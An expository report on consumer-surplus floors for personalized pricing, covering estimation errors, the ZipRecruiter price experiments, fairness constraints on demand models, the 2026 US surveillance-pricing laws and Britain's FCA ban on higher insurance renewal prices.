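At prices between 0.3 and 0.7, the straight line and the logit curve differ by at most one percentage point. The seller would need about 14,000 customers at a price of 0.7 before the difference reached twice its standard error. Both curves also put the most profitable price at about 0.50, so a seller interested only in revenue has little reason to care which one is right. But at a price of 0.4, consumer surplus is 0.180 under the straight line and 0.226 under the logit curve, 26 percent more. Almost all of that difference comes from demand at prices above 0.7.

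### What an error does to a floor

Suppose the seller has to meet a surplus floor of 0.18 and overestimates surplus by 20 percent. It charges about 0.45 instead of 0.40, because its software calculates a surplus of 0.18 at the higher price when customers actually get 0.15.

| Error in estimated surplus | Price | Revenue | Actual surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% too low | 0.33 | 0.221 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.180 |
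| 20% too high | 0.45 | 0.248 | 0.150 |
| 44% too high | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.125 |

Without a floor, customers would get 0.125. The floor was supposed to add 0.055 but adds only 0.025, so an error of 20 percent removes more than half of the protection, and an error of 44 percent removes all of it. A seller that used the logit curve from the first table would charge 0.48 and leave customers 0.134.

The software calculates a surplus of exactly 0.18 in all four rows, so the seller's own compliance report would look the same each time. The seller also has more incentive to look for underestimates than overestimates, because an estimate that is 20 percent too low lowers its revenue by 8 percent, while one that is 20 percent too high raises it by 3 percent.

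### How a search finds the errors

The error may also differ between pricing policies. If so, a system that picks the most profitable policy that passes the test will tend to pick one whose consumer surplus it has overestimated.

Suppose the seller compares 100 policies for personalizing its prices. Each gives customers a true surplus of 0.15, below the floor of 0.18, and earns more than any policy that meets the floor. The seller's estimates of surplus are right on average, with a standard error of 0.015. Each policy has a 2.3 percent chance of appearing to meet the floor. If the errors are independent, however, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one of the 100 will appear to meet it, and the software will then choose a policy that violates the floor.

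Searching over more policies makes this more likely, even though no individual estimate is biased. Estimates from the same data usually have related errors, which lowers the effective number of chances. But software that sets a separate price for each of thousands of customers considers far more than 100 policies.

A search can overestimate revenue in the same way, but the seller then finds the error in its accounts. The seller has no comparable record of consumer surplus.

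### What it costs to measure better

The seller can require a cautious estimate of surplus to meet the floor, rather than its best estimate. If the standard error is 10 percent and the seller subtracts two standard errors, it must aim for an estimated surplus of 0.225. It would then charge 0.33 and earn 8 percent less revenue than if it knew demand exactly. With four times as much data, the standard error halves and the loss falls to 3 percent. To allow for a search through 100 policies, the seller would have to subtract about 3.3 standard errors, and at the original precision it would lose 18 percent of its revenue.

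In *Robust personalized pricing under uncertainty of purchase probabilities*, Ikeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) apply similar caution to personalized pricing, though to protect revenue. They draw many random samples from past customers, fit a demand model to each sample, and measure how much the predicted chance of a purchase varies for each customer and price. They then choose the prices that would earn the most if those chances turned out lower than predicted for a limited number of customers. If a customer has a 10 percent chance of buying at 100 dollars, give or take 2 points, the expected revenue from her is 8 dollars in the worst case instead of 10. Ikeda and colleagues report that their method yields higher expected revenue than methods that ignore the uncertainty.

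The same approach could protect consumers, because a model that overestimates purchases at high prices also overestimates consumer surplus. But it measures only how much the predictions vary between samples. If the seller fits a logit curve to every sample when demand is a straight line, the predictions may hardly vary and still be wrong.

Another remedy is to hold back some data from the search and use it only to test the chosen policy. In the example with 100 policies, if the seller uses half of its data for the search and half for the test, the standard error of the test rises to 0.021, and the chosen policy has about an 8 percent chance of passing by luck. The search also becomes less precise. The seller has to accept the test result, because the selection effect returns if it keeps testing policies on the same data until one passes.

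Neither remedy provides information about prices that the seller has never charged. To get that information, the seller has to charge some customers more. In the running example, a seller that normally charges 0.4 could offer some customers a random price between 0.4 and 1. On average, 30 percent of them would buy. Multiplying that share by the width of the price range, 0.6, gives 0.18, which is the exact surplus at a price of 0.4. This calculation requires no assumption about the shape of demand. With 1,000 customers, the standard error would be about 5 percent of the estimate.

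The seller earns a quarter less from the customers in the test, who lose two thirds of their surplus. If there are 100,000 customers in total, average surplus falls by less than 1 percent, but the customers who bear the loss are the ones the floor is meant to protect. The test can't use discounts instead of higher prices, because discounts don't show how much more existing buyers would have paid. Test prices also have to reach the highest valuations, which is expensive if a few customers value the product at many times its price.

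Finally, a firm can have consumer surplus estimated by a separate team or an outside auditor that gains nothing when prices rise and so has no incentive to ignore errors that favour the firm. However, an auditor that fits the same kind of demand curve to the same sales data will repeat the seller's mistakes, so it needs its own price tests or at least a different demand model.

### An experiment with real prices

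For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2017), Dubé and Misra got unusually good data by working with ZipRecruiter, a website that charges employers a monthly fee to find job candidates. They studied small companies, usually with fewer than 50 employees, that had reached the payment page for the first time.

In the first experiment, in August and September 2015, 7,867 companies each saw one of ten random prices between 19 and 399 dollars. The usual price was 99 dollars. Dubé and Misra used the results to estimate a logit demand model with 133 variables describing each company and the job it wanted to fill. The revised version of the paper, from 2021, predicts these results per company that reached the payment page:

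| Pricing | Monthly revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Original price, $99 | $25.09 | $135 |
| Best single price, $327 | $39.01 | $95 |
| Personalized, $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71 |
| Personalized, at most $499 | $42.21 | $93 |

Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is effectively profit. Moving from 99 dollars to the best single price raises profit by 55 percent. Personalized prices yield 19 percent more profit than the best single price and 86 percent more than the 99-dollar price.

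In the second experiment, that autumn, 5,315 new companies each saw a price of $99, $249, or a personalized amount of at most $499. Revenue per company was $22.57 at $99, $37.79 at $249 and $41.59 with personalized prices, close to the predictions of $25.50, $38.37 and $41.05. Personalized prices earned 10 percent more than the $249 price, but the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.069).

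The predictions for surplus are much less certain. Uncapped personalization lowers total consumer surplus by 23 percent compared with the best single price of 327 dollars, according to the paper's abstract, or by 25 percent according to its detailed results. About 63 percent of companies would pay less than 327 dollars, but a minority would pay far more. No company would pay less than the original 99 dollars, and surplus falls by 47 percent compared with that price.

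The highest price tested in the first experiment was 399 dollars, and 11 percent of the companies shown it still bought. About 12 percent buy at 327 dollars, so demand between 327 and 399 dollars can account for only about 9 of the 95 dollars of surplus. The other nine tenths come from the logit curve's predictions for untested prices above 399 dollars. Those predictions imply that the average buyer at 327 dollars would have paid roughly 1,100 dollars a month. The second experiment doesn't settle whether buyers would have paid that much, because it covered purchases and revenue at prices up to 499 dollars.

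Chicago Booth's *Is a Fair Price the Same Price for All?*, an earlier summary of the same research, gives the same profit gains of 19 and 86 percent but describes the fall in consumer surplus as slight. The profit estimates therefore stayed the same when the analysis was revised, but the description of the harm to consumers changed considerably. With the 499-dollar cap, the 2021 version also finds that surplus falls by only 2 percent, while revenue is still 8 percent higher than with the best single price.

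Whether uncapped personalization raises or lowers consumer welfare also depends on how one adds up surplus across customers. Dubé and Misra tried two averages that give more weight to companies with little surplus. Uncapped personalization raises consumer welfare by 1 percent under one average and 39 percent under the other, because smaller companies tend to pay less and larger ones more.

They also simulated privacy rules that would limit which data ZipRecruiter could use to set prices. They sorted the data into six kinds, such as location, job category and employee benefits, and tested 62 combinations. Some restrictions hurt customers. If ZipRecruiter could use only data on benefits, consumer surplus would be almost $1 lower than if it could also use the type of company and the number of openings. If it could use only the job category, consumer surplus would be over $1 lower than if it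 could also use three other kinds of data.

These differences are small compared with a total surplus of about 80 dollars. Across all the combinations, surplus tended to fall as the company used more data, and customers got less surplus under every combination than under the best single price. The simulations show that a data restriction can backfire, but they don't support letting the company use all its data. Their results, like the other surplus figures, rely on the logit curve at prices far above those tested.

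### Correcting the demand model or the prices

If demand estimates influence who gets a fair price, a firm could try to impose fairness when it makes those estimates. A common idea in machine learning is to require equal accuracy for both groups of customers. Adam Elmachtoub, Hyemi Kim and Jonathan Tan show in *Learning Fair Demand Models* (June 2026) how this can go wrong in pricing. The seller has already fitted each group's demand as well as it can, so it can equalize the errors only by making the more accurate model worse. It can overstate that group's sensitivity to price, which leads to a lower price, or understate it, which leads to a higher one. Both options satisfy the rule, and standard software returns one of them without regard to its effect on customers.

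Even equally accurate predictions wouldn't guarantee equally accurate prices. Kallus and Zhou show that the error in a price depends on the estimated slope of demand as well as its level. Suppose the seller in the running example correctly predicts that half of customers buy at 0.5 but thinks demand falls by 0.8 points, instead of 1, for each one-point increase in price. It then raises its price to 0.56. Revenue falls by less than 2 percent, but consumer surplus falls by 23 percent.

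Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan compare two ways of limiting the gap between groups in price or in the share who buy. The seller can estimate demand as accurately as possible and apply the limit when it sets prices. Or it can choose a slightly distorted demand model for which the most profitable prices already meet the limit. The second approach lets a sales team maximize profit without thinking about fairness.

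Their model has two groups with linear demand a + bp, where a is the size of the market and b is negative. The seller knows a for each group and estimates b from past sales. Suppose the groups are equally large, one has valuations up to 1 and the other up to 2, and production costs nothing. The seller has estimated demand correctly and must close a fifth of the price gap. If past prices were similar in both groups, the results are:

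| Where the limit applies | Price, low group | Price, high group | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.375 |
| When setting prices | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.747 | 0.393 |
| When estimating demand | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.746 | 0.419 |

Both approaches leave the same price gap, but at different price levels. A seller that applies the limit to its prices picks the level that costs it the least profit, while one that applies it to the demand model picks the level that best fits past sales. In this example, a small change in the estimated slope moves the high group's price four times as far as the low group's, so the best fit narrows the gap mostly by lowering the higher price.

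This doesn't happen in every market. Let τ_a be the ratio of the two groups' market sizes a₀/a₁ and τ_b the ratio of their estimated slopes b₀/b₁. If m₀ and m₁ are the averages of the squared past prices in each group, define

*τ_p = [(a₀² m₁) / (a₁² m₀)]^(1/3).*

For a small amount of price fairness, applying the limit during estimation lowers prices for both groups if (τ_p − τ_b)(τ_a − τ_b) is positive and raises them if it is negative. For demand fairness with a positive production cost, the effect is reversed. In the example, τ_a and τ_p are 1 and τ_b is 2, so the product is positive. It is always positive when the groups' market sizes and average squared past prices match and their slopes differ. A regulator could therefore use sales data to check the condition, although a seller could influence the result by choosing its past prices strategically.

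Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan tested both approaches on the Swedish vaccine survey that Xu and colleagues also used. They took 1,151 people who had never had the vaccine, split them into two groups at an income of 20,000 kronor, and estimated a logit model from 14 characteristics such as age, education and exposure to ticks. The table shows changes compared with having no fairness rule.

| Rule | Applied to | Profit | Consumer surplus |
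|---|---|---|---|
| Close 40% of the gap in average price | demand model | −0.7% | +11.4% |
| | prices | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Close 40% of the gap in the share who buy | demand model | −10.9% | −42.6% |
| | prices | 0.0% | −0.1% |
| Strictest cap on each person's price | demand model | −12.5% | +55.8% |
| | prices | −5.2% | +32.5% |
| Highest minimum on each person's predicted chance of buying | demand model | −43.5% | +113.2% |
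| | prices | −0.9% | +4.3% |

The first two rules followed the pattern in the theory. When the aim was equal demand, applying the limit to prices was much safer than applying it to the demand model, until the rule closed the whole gap. At that point, customers gained 11 percent if the limit applied to the demand model and lost slightly if it applied to prices. Requiring equal accuracy lowered consumer surplus by 5 to 9 percent.

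These results come from simulated purchases. The researchers replaced the survey answers with choices generated by an assumed logit curve, so they knew the true surplus exactly, which no seller would know. They measured the results on a fifth of the sample, or about 230 people. In a separate test with artificial data, a seller that fully equalized the predicted share of buyers still left a gap in the actual share.

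Estimation errors can also make a constraint profitable. In one example, a seller underestimates how sensitive a group is to price and charges it 2.16 instead of the profit-maximizing 2.00. A price cap of 2.00 would raise profit by 0.6 percent and that group's surplus by 18 percent.

### When choices don't reveal welfare

Even a seller that knew every customer's willingness to pay might not know how much each customer benefits from a purchase. Suppose a customer pays 50 dollars for a product she believes is worth 80 dollars to her. Her measured surplus is 30 dollars, but if the product turns out to be worth 20, she has lost 30. A customer who lets an expensive insurance policy renew because she didn't read the letter also appears to value it at more than the premium. A rule that requires a minimum measured surplus might reward deception, since software that also writes product descriptions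 could raise measured surplus by exaggerating a product's benefits.

Willingness to pay can also be a poor measure of how much a product benefits someone. A person who depends on a medicine may be willing to pay almost anything for it, so the seller can raise the price sharply while measured consumer surplus stays large. A poor household may be willing to pay very little for a bed net that would protect its children from malaria. Kallus and Zhou attribute such low valuations to lack of money and difficulty accounting for future health benefits, rather than indifference to health. They also cite pink razors, which cost more than otherwise identical ones, as a case where willingness to pay reflects social expectations about gender.

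For these reasons, Kallus and Zhou propose limiting observable quantities, such as the prices different groups face, the share of people who buy, and later outcomes such as whether people catch malaria. In their general formulation, the seller maximizes revenue plus weighted terms for access and later outcomes, while covering its costs and keeping the gap in average prices between groups within a limit.

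Prices and purchases are easy to record, but to learn how a product affects health, a researcher has to separate its effect from other differences between buyers and non-buyers. Random discounts can help. If families who receive a discount buy more bed nets and later have less malaria, the nets are probably the reason. This assumes that the discount affects health only by leading more families to buy, which may be wrong if people who pay more for a net are more careful to use it. In lending, a higher interest rate may itself cause borrowers to default, though Kallus and Zhou describe the evidence on this as mixed.

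A system can still learn something about valuations without a demand model. If one customer refuses to pay $20 and another agrees to pay $30, the second values the product more, assuming that anyone who would buy at one price would also buy at a lower one. Kallus and Zhou use such pairs to check whether prices direct products to the people who value them most. The method ranks customers but doesn't measure how much any of them gains.

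Limits on observable quantities can miss harm that a measure of surplus would capture. For example, a rule about access alone still allows perfect price discrimination. A price ceiling avoids that problem. In the running example, a ceiling of 0.4 has the same effect as a surplus floor of 0.18. Someone still has to estimate demand to choose the ceiling, but the pricing software can't search for policies that exploit the errors in that estimate. However, if demand changes, a ceiling of 0.4 may no longer keep surplus at 0.18.

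### When customers respond to the policy

The constraint itself may change demand. Suppose customers in the running example get used to the prices they see, so that a price cut of 0.10 eventually lowers everyone's valuation by 0.04. The seller cuts its price from 0.50 to 0.40 to meet the surplus floor of 0.18, but after customers adjust, their surplus is only 0.157. The seller estimates demand again and charges 0.36, and surplus settles at 0.171. If it keeps doing this, the price approaches 0.33, where surplus is 0.18 and revenue is 0.20 instead of the expected 0.24.

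*Projected Gradient Descent for Constrained Decision-Dependent Optimization* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies problems in which a decision changes the data behind both the objective and the limit. It looks for a *constrained equilibrium*, a decision that is the best permitted choice given the data it produces. The price of 0.33 in the example is such an equilibrium. The paper's method repeatedly takes a small step toward a better decision and then moves to the nearest point that meets the current limit. The paper proves that this method reaches the equilibrium if people don't react too strongly. In the example, the seller's repeated corrections would never settle if valuations fell by more than the price cut.

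Wang and colleagues say that their method stays within the limit throughout, unlike dual ascent, which can break it along the way. But each new decision only has to meet the limit as it stood under the previous decision. The seller in the example met the floor every time according to its latest data, yet customers got less than 0.18 after every adjustment. To avoid this, the seller would have to predict customers' reaction or leave a margin for it. It is also not obvious whether the customers' surplus should depend on their valuations before or after they got used to the lower price.

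Customers may also change their behaviour to get a lower price. ZipRecruiter sets personalized prices from what companies report about themselves, so a company could try to look smaller or less generous than it is. Dubé and Misra consider this unlikely because false answers would lead to less suitable job candidates, the prices aren't public, and the formula is too complicated to guess. They accept that this might not last. If companies with high valuations learned to look like companies with low ones, the seller would underestimate consumer surplus, and a floor would cost it more revenue than intended.

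## What has been seen where limits on price differences apply in real markets?

In 2026 several American states and cities moved to restrict personalized pricing, partly because of a test of prices on Instacart, a grocery delivery service. Consumer Reports and two advocacy groups ran the test, and Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) reports the results.

In each of five tests in September 2025, volunteers put the same 18 to 20 items from one store into their Instacart carts at the same time and sent in screenshots of the prices. The tests covered three Safeway stores and two Target stores. Of the 437 people who submitted prices, 193 sent data complete enough to analyze.

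About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Totals for the same basket varied by about 7 percent, which Groundwork Collaborative converts into $1,200 a year for a household of four. A household would pay that much more than another only if it always got the highest total and the other always got the lowest. If prices vary at random, most households fall in between.

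The prices seem to have varied at random. The researchers compared shoppers by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant. Instacart said that it assigned shoppers to prices randomly and used no personal data, although brands that advertise on the site may use behavioural data to target discounts. A sample of 193 volunteers could miss a weak link to personal characteristics. Still, a ban on using personal data would probably not have prevented the price differences that are the best-known evidence behind the new laws. A 10 percent cap on price dispersion would have ruled out many of them.

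Such a cap would also have the drawback of limiting random price tests, which let a seller measure consumer surplus without assuming a demand curve. The Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reported that Instacart ended its tests on December 22, 2025.

There is less evidence of prices that depend on personal data. In *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, Smalley (2026) describes one case: a reporter changed his browser's location and found that people in Phoenix were offered lower rates than people in San Francisco for the same New York hotel rooms. But she notes that public evidence is limited. In Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), the retail analyst Neil Saunders says such pricing is not yet widespread among mainstream retailers. In October 2026 the Federal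 Trade Commission ordered nine companies, including Uber, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data in pricing.

### Laws that restrict the data

Lawmakers call the practice *surveillance pricing*. The National Law Review describes the Maryland and Connecticut laws in detail, and WHYY's *New Jersey Gov. Sherrill signs the Fair Price Protection Act* covers New Jersey's. For New York, the main accounts are *New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, and WXXI News' *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive* (2026).

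| Place | Sellers covered | What the rule forbids | Main exemptions | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Food stores of at least 15,000 square feet and food-delivery services | Using a customer's personal data to charge that customer more for untaxed food | Certain promotions, loyalty programs, retention offers, differences in cost or local demand | In force since October 1 |
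| Connecticut | Retailers and delivery services | Customizing a price for a person or group with personal data collected through technology | Specified discounts, loyalty programs, offers to win or keep customers, differences in cost or market | In force from July 1, 2027 |
| New Jersey | Accounts differ | Using data such as location, browsing history and income to set a price | Loyalty programs and discounts, according to the governor | Signed July 23 |
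| New York City | Businesses generally | Using an algorithm and personal data to offer customers different prices for the same thing | Loyalty programs, discounts for groups such as veterans, discounts based only on purchases from the seller | Passed by the Council on November 12 |
| New York State | Most businesses | The same as in the city | Insurance, credit checks, loyalty programs and other discounts open to all who qualify | Passed by the legislature on June 4, unsigned |

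Maryland's law uses the term "dynamic pricing" for what economists call personalized pricing. An earlier version would also have stopped stores from using data to raise prices for a group of consumers. The final version refers only to a single consumer, so a store that charges more to everyone with a certain profile may have more freedom in Maryland than it will have in Connecticut.

Governor Mikie Sherrill signed New Jersey's law in July, according to ABC7 New York's *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey* (2026). WHYY says the law covers goods and services in general, but the state's attorney general and a business association both spoke of groceries. The privacy organization EPIC also calls it a grocery law in *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*. Smalley reports that Seattle enacted a ban similar to New York City's in October.

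The New York City Council passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing by 44 votes to 5. According to Common Dreams' *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), the bill becomes law after 30 days unless Mayor Zohran Mamdani vetoes it, and he has indicated that he will sign it. On December 2, Tagvoryan, Reilly and Topper still mentioned only the Council's approval in *Dynamic Pricing Laws Raise Stakes For Retailers' Data Use* (2026). The ban takes effect a year after signing.

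The state bill, the One Fair Price Act, was still awaiting Governor Kathy Hochul's decision on November 24. She has until the end of 2026 to act, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Just Banned Shops From Charging You More*, and the ban would take effect 180 days after the bill becomes law. For now, the state only requires businesses to disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price.

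Mondaq reported that California's bill, AB 2564, passed the state Assembly on May 27 and was pending in the Senate in June. Neither Smalley nor EPIC includes California among the places that had bans in November, so the bill had probably not become law by then. A separate California law, in force since January, restricts pricing software that draws on competitors' data.

### Why a ban on data doesn't guarantee a benefit

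These laws restrict the information a seller can use to set prices, whereas a surplus floor sets a minimum on the consumer surplus that results. A seller that uses no personal data can still charge everyone the monopoly price. Denying a seller information can even lower consumer surplus, as it does in the running example's two-way split and, slightly, in Dubé and Misra's ZipRecruiter simulations.

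In a Bronx Times opinion piece, *Governor Hochul*, the state bill's sponsors write that ZipRecruiter's profits rose 84 percent when it used data on location, industry and employee benefits. That is close to Dubé and Misra's estimate. But raising the price for everyone would have produced nearly two thirds of both that profit gain and the loss in consumer surplus, and a ban on personalized pricing would allow a uniform increase.

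Exemptions for discounts create another gap, because a seller can raise its list price and then discount selectively. Suppose 40 percent of a shop's customers value a product at $10 and 60 percent value it at $5. With one price, the shop charges $5, which earns $5 per customer instead of the $4 it would earn at $10. Customers gain $2 on average. Now suppose the shop can use past purchases to tell the two groups apart and may offer discounts on that basis. It lists the product at $10 and gives the second group half off. Everyone still buys and nobody pays more than the list price, but the shop now earns $7 per customer and consumer surplus is zero.

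New York City's bill limits the data that businesses may use to set personalized discounts. A business may use a customer's purchase history with it, but may not combine that history with browsing behaviour or data bought from others. Even when a discount is lawful, the business must tell customers who ask what personal data it considered and how. City officials can demand the underlying data, so they can check compliance without estimating anyone's willingness to pay, but they could not tell from those records whether customers were better off.

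The state bill requires sellers to offer discounts uniformly to everyone who qualifies. It allows coupons for things a family often buys but not discounts meant to close a sale after someone has put an item in the cart. Mike Durant, who leads a trade group for the state's grocers that opposes the bill, predicted to WXXI News that its members would stop offering loyalty programs if the bill became law. If he is right, customers who now get the discounts would lose those savings unless competition forced stores to lower their list prices.

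### Britain's ban on higher renewal prices

Britain has had a different kind of limit in place long enough to measure its effects. Since January 1, 2022, home and motor insurers have had to offer renewing customers a price no higher than the equivalent one for a new customer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) introduced the rule to stop *price walking*, the practice of raising loyal customers' prices each year.

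As a constraint, it reads

*renewal price ≤ new-customer price for the same risk.*

This rule compares prices directly, unlike the American laws. Insurers can still charge more to people who are more likely to make a claim, and they can charge existing customers less than new ones. The new-customer price is partly hypothetical, because the insurer has to work out what it would have charged a renewing customer if she were new. Insurers must regularly confirm that they comply, and the FCA investigates those whose figures look suspicious.

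FCA economists evaluated the reforms in 2025. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, compared what existing and new customers paid:

| Market | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Home | Existing customers paid £95.38 more | Existing customers paid £49.17 more |
| Motor | Existing customers paid £20.76 less | Existing customers paid £109.19 less |

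The FCA wanted the gap between new and existing customers' prices to grow in motor insurance. Drivers who renew are much less risky on average than new customers, so similar prices for both meant that loyal customers were overpaying. After the reforms, the average price rose by £111.14 for new motor customers and by £22.71 for existing ones. In home insurance, where the remaining gap looks like a violation, the FCA's investigations of individual insurers generally found technical errors or differences in margin that the insurers could explain.

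These averages don't isolate the effect of the rule, because insurance became more expensive for other reasons over the same period. Chan and colleagues therefore estimated what prices would have been without the reforms. They found that the reforms lowered motor premiums by an average of £6.63 per policy but had no statistically significant effect on home premiums. The motor saving is a little over 1 percent of the average home or motor premium in 2024, which was about £520. Their central estimate of the ten-year saving on motor insurance is £1.6 billion, with a range from £163 million to £3.0 billion. The FCA had predicted savings of £2.5 billion for motor and another £1.7 billion for home.

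The reforms seem to have changed the price gap between new and existing customers much more than they changed the average price. Existing motor customers gained about £88 relative to new ones, more than ten times the average saving. Some of that shift may reflect changes in who switches insurer, because the group of new customers was different before and after the reforms. The FCA had warned that regular switchers could lose out.

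A lower premium also benefits customers only if the insurance is as good as before. Average claim payouts stayed stable and cover limits rose, but motor customers had to pay more of each claim themselves. Chan and colleagues found no fall in the number of features in insurers' core products. James Daley of Fairer Finance, a consumer group, objects that the evaluation plays down the "hollowing out" of cover, even though it cites research showing that the number of basic "essentials" policies tripled. Both findings could be correct if insurers left their main policies unchanged and added cheaper ones with less cover. Customers who switched to those policies would then have paid less partly because they were less well covered.

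Among firms that reported their compliance costs, small firms spent £0.8 million a year and large firms spent £1.2 million, which was more than the FCA had expected. Reporting was voluntary, so firms with high costs may have been more likely to respond.

### Could the rule make everyone pay more?

Walter Beckert and Paolo Siciliani argue in ProMarket that limits on charging existing customers more than new ones can raise prices for both groups. In their model, a large incumbent and a small challenger sell the same product. Customers differ in how hard they find it to switch, and the incumbent's customers find it harder than the challenger's.

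Suppose that the incumbent has 80 percent of customers, whose switching costs are spread evenly between $0 and $120. The challenger has the other 20 percent, with switching costs between $0 and $60. Everyone buys from one company or the other, and the product costs nothing to make.

If both companies can charge new and existing customers different prices, the incumbent charges its own customers $80 and the challenger offers them $40. The third of customers with switching costs below $40 leave. If each company must charge a single price, the challenger can't offer $40 without also cutting the price for its own customers. It charges $60 instead, and the incumbent, facing a weaker rival, raises its price to $90.

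| Customers | Separate prices | One price per company |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the incumbent | $80 | $90 |
| Leave the incumbent | $40 | $60 |
| Stay with the challenger | $40 | $60 |
| Leave the challenger | $20 | None leave |
| Average payment | $60 | $78 |

Every customer pays more, including the loyal ones the rule was meant to protect. Fewer people switch, which saves them an average of $3 in switching costs, far less than the extra $18 they pay. Beckert and Siciliani find that a cap on the ratio between the two prices has a milder version of the same effect, and that prices approach the single-price level as the cap tightens. The same is true of a rule that helps existing customers find and move to their own company's cheaper offer.

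Both companies earn more under a single price. In the example, the challenger's profit rises by half, which would encourage other companies to enter the market. The model covers only one period, so it leaves out any later fall in prices from new competition. Beckert and Siciliani consider the case for entry strongest when the limit applies only to the incumbent.

The British rule, which is close to the single-price case, is estimated to have slightly lowered average motor premiums. This doesn't support the prediction that everyone pays more, although for home insurance the evaluation can't rule out an increase. The prediction also comes from a model with one dominant seller, whereas the FCA expected strong competition for new customers to hold prices down.

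The FCA's other reforms may also explain part of the difference. On the same day as the price rule, the FCA required insurers to make it easy to cancel automatic renewal, which lowers switching costs. In the example, a 23 percent reduction in switching costs would cancel the increase in the average payment. The estimate of £6.63 covers the combined reforms, so the price rule alone could have raised premiums while easier cancellation lowered them. A regulator that copied only the price rule might get a worse result than Britain did.

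The competition argument applies less to the American laws, because many of them allow introductory offers. Connecticut exempts offers to win new customers, and New York City lets sellers on online marketplaces offer a one-time welcome discount. Companies can therefore keep competing for each other's customers, but loyal customers may still pay more than new ones, which is the harm the British rule targets.

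### Laws with no results yet

None of the American bans has been in force long enough to evaluate. Maryland's had been in effect for two months by early December 2026, Connecticut's starts in July 2027, and New York City's can't take effect before late 2027.

Maryland's law may be the easiest to study, because it exempts food stores smaller than 15,000 square feet. Researchers could compare how prices change in stores just above and just below that size, if they have data from before October 2026. They would need prices from many shoppers at each store, as in the Instacart tests, because average shelf prices wouldn't show whether customers paid different amounts. They would also have to count discounts, because a store could comply by withdrawing them. Instacart's own prices would be a poor test, because the company ended its price experiments nine months before the law took effect.
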